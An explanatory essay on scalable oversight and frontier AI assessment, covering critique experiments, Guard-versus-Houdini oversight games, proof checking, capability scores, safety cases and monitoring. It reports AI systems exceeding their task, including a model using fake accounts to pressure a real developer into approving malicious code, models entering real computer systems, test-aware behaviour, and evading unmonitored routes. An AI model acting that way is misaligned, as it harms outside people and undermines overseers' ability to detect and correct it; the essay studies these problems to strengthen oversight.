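A second AI can offer a different kind of help by writing critiques that point to possible flaws for the judge to check, as Leike suggested for long programs. Bowman and colleagues describe proposals in which people also train the critic, rewarding it for useful criticisms. But Recchia and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs even when they could write correct ones.

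In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues tried something close to a critique. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. The model was again right 75 percent of the time. For each question, participants read its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For a translation containing the Lojban word "klaku", one suggestion was to look up the word's exact meaning.

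The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who didn't. Experts thought that, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that these lists were poor, but it doesn't show that good critiques would fail.

Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Some later participants earned $15 for every correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers also rose.

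Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible. Finding no contradiction is a reason to trust an answer only if the search would probably have found one, and a non-expert searching for 20 minutes may miss a subtle legal exception. People who weighed such evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they learned more. But participants may have been too cautious before their research. Nobody in the main experiment did the research before seeing the model's answer, and having some participants do so would be a better test.

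Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73 percent of the time. Two of them scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. The group is too small to show whether people do better without AI, but its results show why an experiment on AI help needs to compare it with ordinary web search as well as with simply accepting the AI's answers.

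Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method for helping human judges had beaten a modern leading model that chose its own answers. They tried only simple methods themselves, and they say their results reveal little about more elaborate ones, such as full debates.

### Oversight across a wider gap

None of these experiments shows how quickly people's accuracy falls as the model gets further ahead of them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with AI models on both sides. A "Guard" model tried to stop a "Houdini" model from evading its oversight in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a malicious feature in a computer program, and a role-play about an AI trying to escape its developer.

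The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini, and tracked how these rose with its general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and these ratings may partly reflect style. They calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard. They allowed for a chain of Guards, each overseeing a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70 percent chance would both succeed only 49 percent of the time.

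With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for the hidden feature and 9.4 percent for the escape. These rates fell as the gap widened. Debate's rate was much higher than the others, but a judge guessing between the two sides would be right half the time.

Engels and colleagues found that stronger models judged debates better but did not win more of them as debaters, which they consider promising. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. In the programming game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their malicious programs worked, not because they hid the malicious part better. The results therefore depend heavily on the details of each game, and a human judge's success could fall faster or more slowly than in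 these games.

### Where people still add something

Researchers can collect human and AI answers separately and use the human answer only where it is more likely to be right, instead of having people check everything. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without specialist training. The questions covered general and expert knowledge, long documents and spotting deception.

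On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the majority of the human raters was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3 percent, a gain of about four questions over the model alone, which could easily be luck. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached only about 78 percent.

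Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for the model alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. So they mostly learned to agree with the model when it was right, which they could also have done by always accepting its answer.

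People did best relative to the model on a set of conversations in which an AI might have been pursuing a hidden aim. They judged 83.3 percent correctly and the model 81.7 percent, a difference of one conversation out of 60. But the two made different mistakes. People were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, and the model was better at noticing technical threats. People can recognise some kinds of manipulation from everyday experience, without knowing anything about computing.

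Xu and colleagues couldn't make much use of this difference. On the deception tests, the model's confidence didn't predict whether it was right, so they couldn't use it to choose which conversations to send to a person. Splitting the task into smaller questions made the results worse. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model generated questions about gardening but none about whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously.

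## What the evidence means for people who assess frontier AI systems

In most of the experiments with AI, people judged answers one at a time. Someone assessing a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable of its time, also has to judge what it could do if it tried, whether its research plans are good, and whether it would behave as well when nobody is watching. These tasks range from ones that hardly depend on the assessor's own skill to ones that depend almost entirely on it, and the table lists them in that order.

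| Task | What settles it | What the assessor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a test | An answer key | Whether the questions resemble the uses that matter |
| Scoring a contest | The result | Whether the opponents were strong and varied enough |
| Accepting a machine-checked proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Looking for contradictions | A rule that correct answers must obey | Which rules apply |
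| Choosing a research plan | Results, perhaps years later | Nearly everything, until then |
| Accepting an explanation | Evidence for each claim in it | Whether it gives the real reason |
| Accepting a claim of good intent | Behaviour when it matters | Whether behaviour so far is typical |

### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof checker Lean followed the next day. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Someone who can't follow the argument can therefore still be confident that the theorem is true as stated.

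As the cryptographer Matthew Green warned, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, and Lean's conventions can mislead a careless reader. For example, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0 if both are natural numbers, because no natural number is negative. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore not mean what it seems to.

Even a statement without such traps takes some knowledge to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the stronger result that this can happen with no outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*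 (2026). A proof checker doesn't flag this difference, so the reader has to notice it and know why it matters.

The same division of labour appeared in cryptography that November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, which underlie codes designed to resist quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). But it took specialists to judge whether the main result, a new quantum algorithm, endangered anyone. A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but they expect it to improve.

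A specialist has to compare the problem in the theorem with the problem that protects the standards to reach the first conclusion, and other specialists can repeat that comparison. The second is a forecast, and no proof checker can test it. The panel did at least allow for improvement, which the Go professionals failed to do before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

### Scores and what they leave out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable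 answers.

An assessor who can't program can rank models by these scores. Making the test is much harder, and gets harder as models improve. Having two skilled people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on its ability. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to set that limit. METR concluded that the model was probably still unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

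Scores also cover some kinds of work much better than others. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. It warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

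These results suggest that a model's test scores overstate how well it does work that is hard to check, but the evidence comes from people's opinions of that work. METR's staff know a great deal about evaluations, so they are probably right about today's models. If a later model designed a good evaluation whose point they couldn't see, they might reject that too.

### Choosing between research proposals

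In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well language models judge AI safety research. The models chose one proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model's choices matched expert labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

A score of 60 percent means agreeing with the experts on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. The test is therefore weak evidence that even the best model shared any of the experts' taste. In Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Rapid progress in mathematics and software evidently hasn't brought agreement with experts about research.

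A low score doesn't show that the models are bad judges of research, though. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If two equally accurate experts make independent mistakes and agree on 77 percent of pairs, each is right on about 87 percent. A perfect judge scored against one expert's labels would then match only about 87 percent of them, and its correct answers on the rest would be marked wrong. But experts may share mistakes, such as a preference for methods they know. Their agreement would then overstate their accuracy, and a model that identified the flaw in a familiar method would score worse than one that missed it.

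A model that scored reliably below 50 percent would have to be detecting a real difference between the proposals and choosing the ones the experts rejected. Its taste might be worse than the experts' or better, and the labels couldn't show which. But with 92 pairs, a score somewhat below half can easily be due to chance.

Expert labels can show whether a model makes the same choices as experts, which is what a research manager needs to know before letting it sort proposals. To find out whether the model or the experts judge research better, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. That may take months, and some safety proposals are about systems that don't exist yet.

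### When safety depends on what a system can't do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

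METR's main reason is an inability argument. A major advantage of such arguments is that people can accept them without knowing what the system is trying to do. For example, if a model can't break into a bank's computers, assessors don't need to know whether it would try.

The argument that a system is safe because it isn't competent enough to be dangerous needs an estimate of the system's competence, and it fails if assessors underrate systems more able than themselves. A judge who answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and grades by comparing answers with their own, would give a perfect 20-question test about 12 marks. If a system becomes dangerous once it can answer 16 of the questions, that judge would call even a perfect system safe.

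METR's tests have answer keys, so they don't shrink a strong model's score in this way. A model can still be underrated if it doesn't show its full ability on a test, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools or because it wasn't trying. It can also be underrated when tests become too easy and assessors have to rely on opinion instead. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the case that it couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

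METR thought this survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are often poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In the original version of the review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of the relevant fields since its release.

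The June evaluation of Mythos 5 also relied partly on opinion. METR saw the model misread subtle instructions, an error that is fairly easy to recognise. On an open-ended research task, METR also thought the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. That judgment may well be right, but professional Go players also thought AlphaGo's 37th move looked strange. A better researcher's choice of what to measure might look like a mistake to a weaker one, and only the results could show whether it was.

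Assessors can also overrate a system. OpenAI's models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original tests, so anyone who extrapolated from those tests would expect too much of them. Overrating a harmless system delays something useful, but underrating a dangerous one may lead a company to release it.

Inability arguments also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Risk Report covered models as of 15 July 2026, and METR's review appeared on 20 October. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a typical frontier model could by then handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR couldn't say for certain whether they had, even with extensive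 access to non-public data.

Once a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety case has to depend on evidence that the system wouldn't try or that safeguards would stop it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 20 percent chance that it would try, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. If the first figure rises to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but METR's review leaves Anthropic in a similar position. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already gave limited ability as one reason for agreeing that the risk was very low. A year later, limited ability was the main reason, even though the models had become much more capable.

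### What a system says about itself

People tend to believe fluent explanations too readily, so assessors who rely on a system's own explanations risk overrating the truth of what it says. They could also underrate what the system can do, and both errors make it look safer than it is.

Parts of an explanation are often easy to check. If a model says it deleted a file because there was a second copy, the assessor can look for the copy. Establishing whether that was the model's actual reason is much harder, because a model that deleted the file for some other reason could also have noticed the copy.

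Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Objections in such a review may be useful because readers can check them. Claude's agreement would be much less useful, because a model that was hiding something would probably agree with a sound assessment, just as a trustworthy model would.

A model's good behaviour is also hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and in nine of the 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

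An assessor needs little skill to see that using fake accounts to push malicious code is bad behaviour, but explaining why newer models behaved better is much harder. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. Both organisations employ experts, but good behaviour in a test fits either explanation.

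AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of its test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may behave well for other reasons. But suppose an assessor sees no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs and trusts only the 40 in which the model didn't mention a test. All 1,000 clean runs would be good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, while 40 only suggest that it is below about 7 percent. Even those 40 may mislead, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

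METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR would have been less confident that the risk was low if the model hadn't already been in public use.

### Failures that are rare or hidden

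Experience in public use is a kind of outcome test, and outcome tests work best for failures that happen often. If a system fails in a share r of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If a system fails on a fraction r of tasks, its chance of completing n test runs without a failure is about 5 percent when r is 3 divided by n. A clean record over 1,000 runs therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a company whose model does ten million tasks a day could still face 30,000 failures a day. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million clean runs.

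Rare failures are also hard to find in the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

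Finding all four known incidents again shows that the new method can detect such incidents. But a method that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find, since an earlier search had already turned up three of them. And a Claude model reviewing another Claude model's work might miss some of the same problems.

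Deliberately hidden failures are harder still. The formula assumes that the test runs are like the runs that matter. A system that behaves well only during tests breaks that assumption, so running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this, because the absence of observed misconduct is reassuring only if Anthropic would have observed it. The report also argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause harm, so monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the model always uses a route that nobody monitors, repeated attempts don't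 make it more likely to be caught. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Limiting a system without matching it

Assessors don't have to be as capable as a system to limit what it can do. AISI's security tests gave models internet access by default when Mythos 5 misbehaved, but no longer do. A model without a connection can't contact a real developer, whatever its goals. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system. An engineer can test whether a machine is online without understanding anything about the model running on it. Gaps that no engineer knows about are more worrying, and a more capable system is more likely to find them.

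Assessors can also detect a system's mistakes without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that couldn't all be right. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the person's criminal record.

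An assessor who knows nothing about politics can still find some errors in a model's political forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 60 percent chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent but come to 120, so at least one of them is at least 10 points too high.

Passing such a check proves much less than failing it. A model that answered "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question would never contradict itself in this way, nor would a system that told the same lie every time. The assessor also needs to know which rules apply. For example, mirroring a chess position changes nothing important if neither side can castle, but it can matter if either side still can.

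Another approach is to plant failures and count how many the assessors find, as Nasr and Carlini did when they planted random keys for their attack to recover. A company could hide 50 security flaws in programs and see how many its monitoring detects. Because the planted flaws are known, the assessors can tell which ones were missed, but this only covers flaws that people, or the models helping them, thought to plant.

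These methods give assessors a real chance of containing a system more capable than they are. Assessors can also combine the methods, so that a model has to get past several barriers that work in different ways. But each method covers only the behaviour that someone thought to restrict or test.

### Questions without an answer key

Nobody has verified answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether a system would still follow instructions once it could safely ignore them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

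Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is premature to ask outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. Evaluators should instead investigate specific questions about risk and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence and see which evaluators do careful work.

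Publishing the evidence behind an assessment would help in the same way as publishing an expert's track record. People with different skills could look for different mistakes, so less would depend on the judgment of one small team. It would help less with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, and companies have commercial reasons to keep much of the evidence secret.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates both difficulties. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Outside readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, much like Goldman's novice with an expert whose reasons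 are inaccessible to the novice. The METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and they remained very uncertain about how to combine it.
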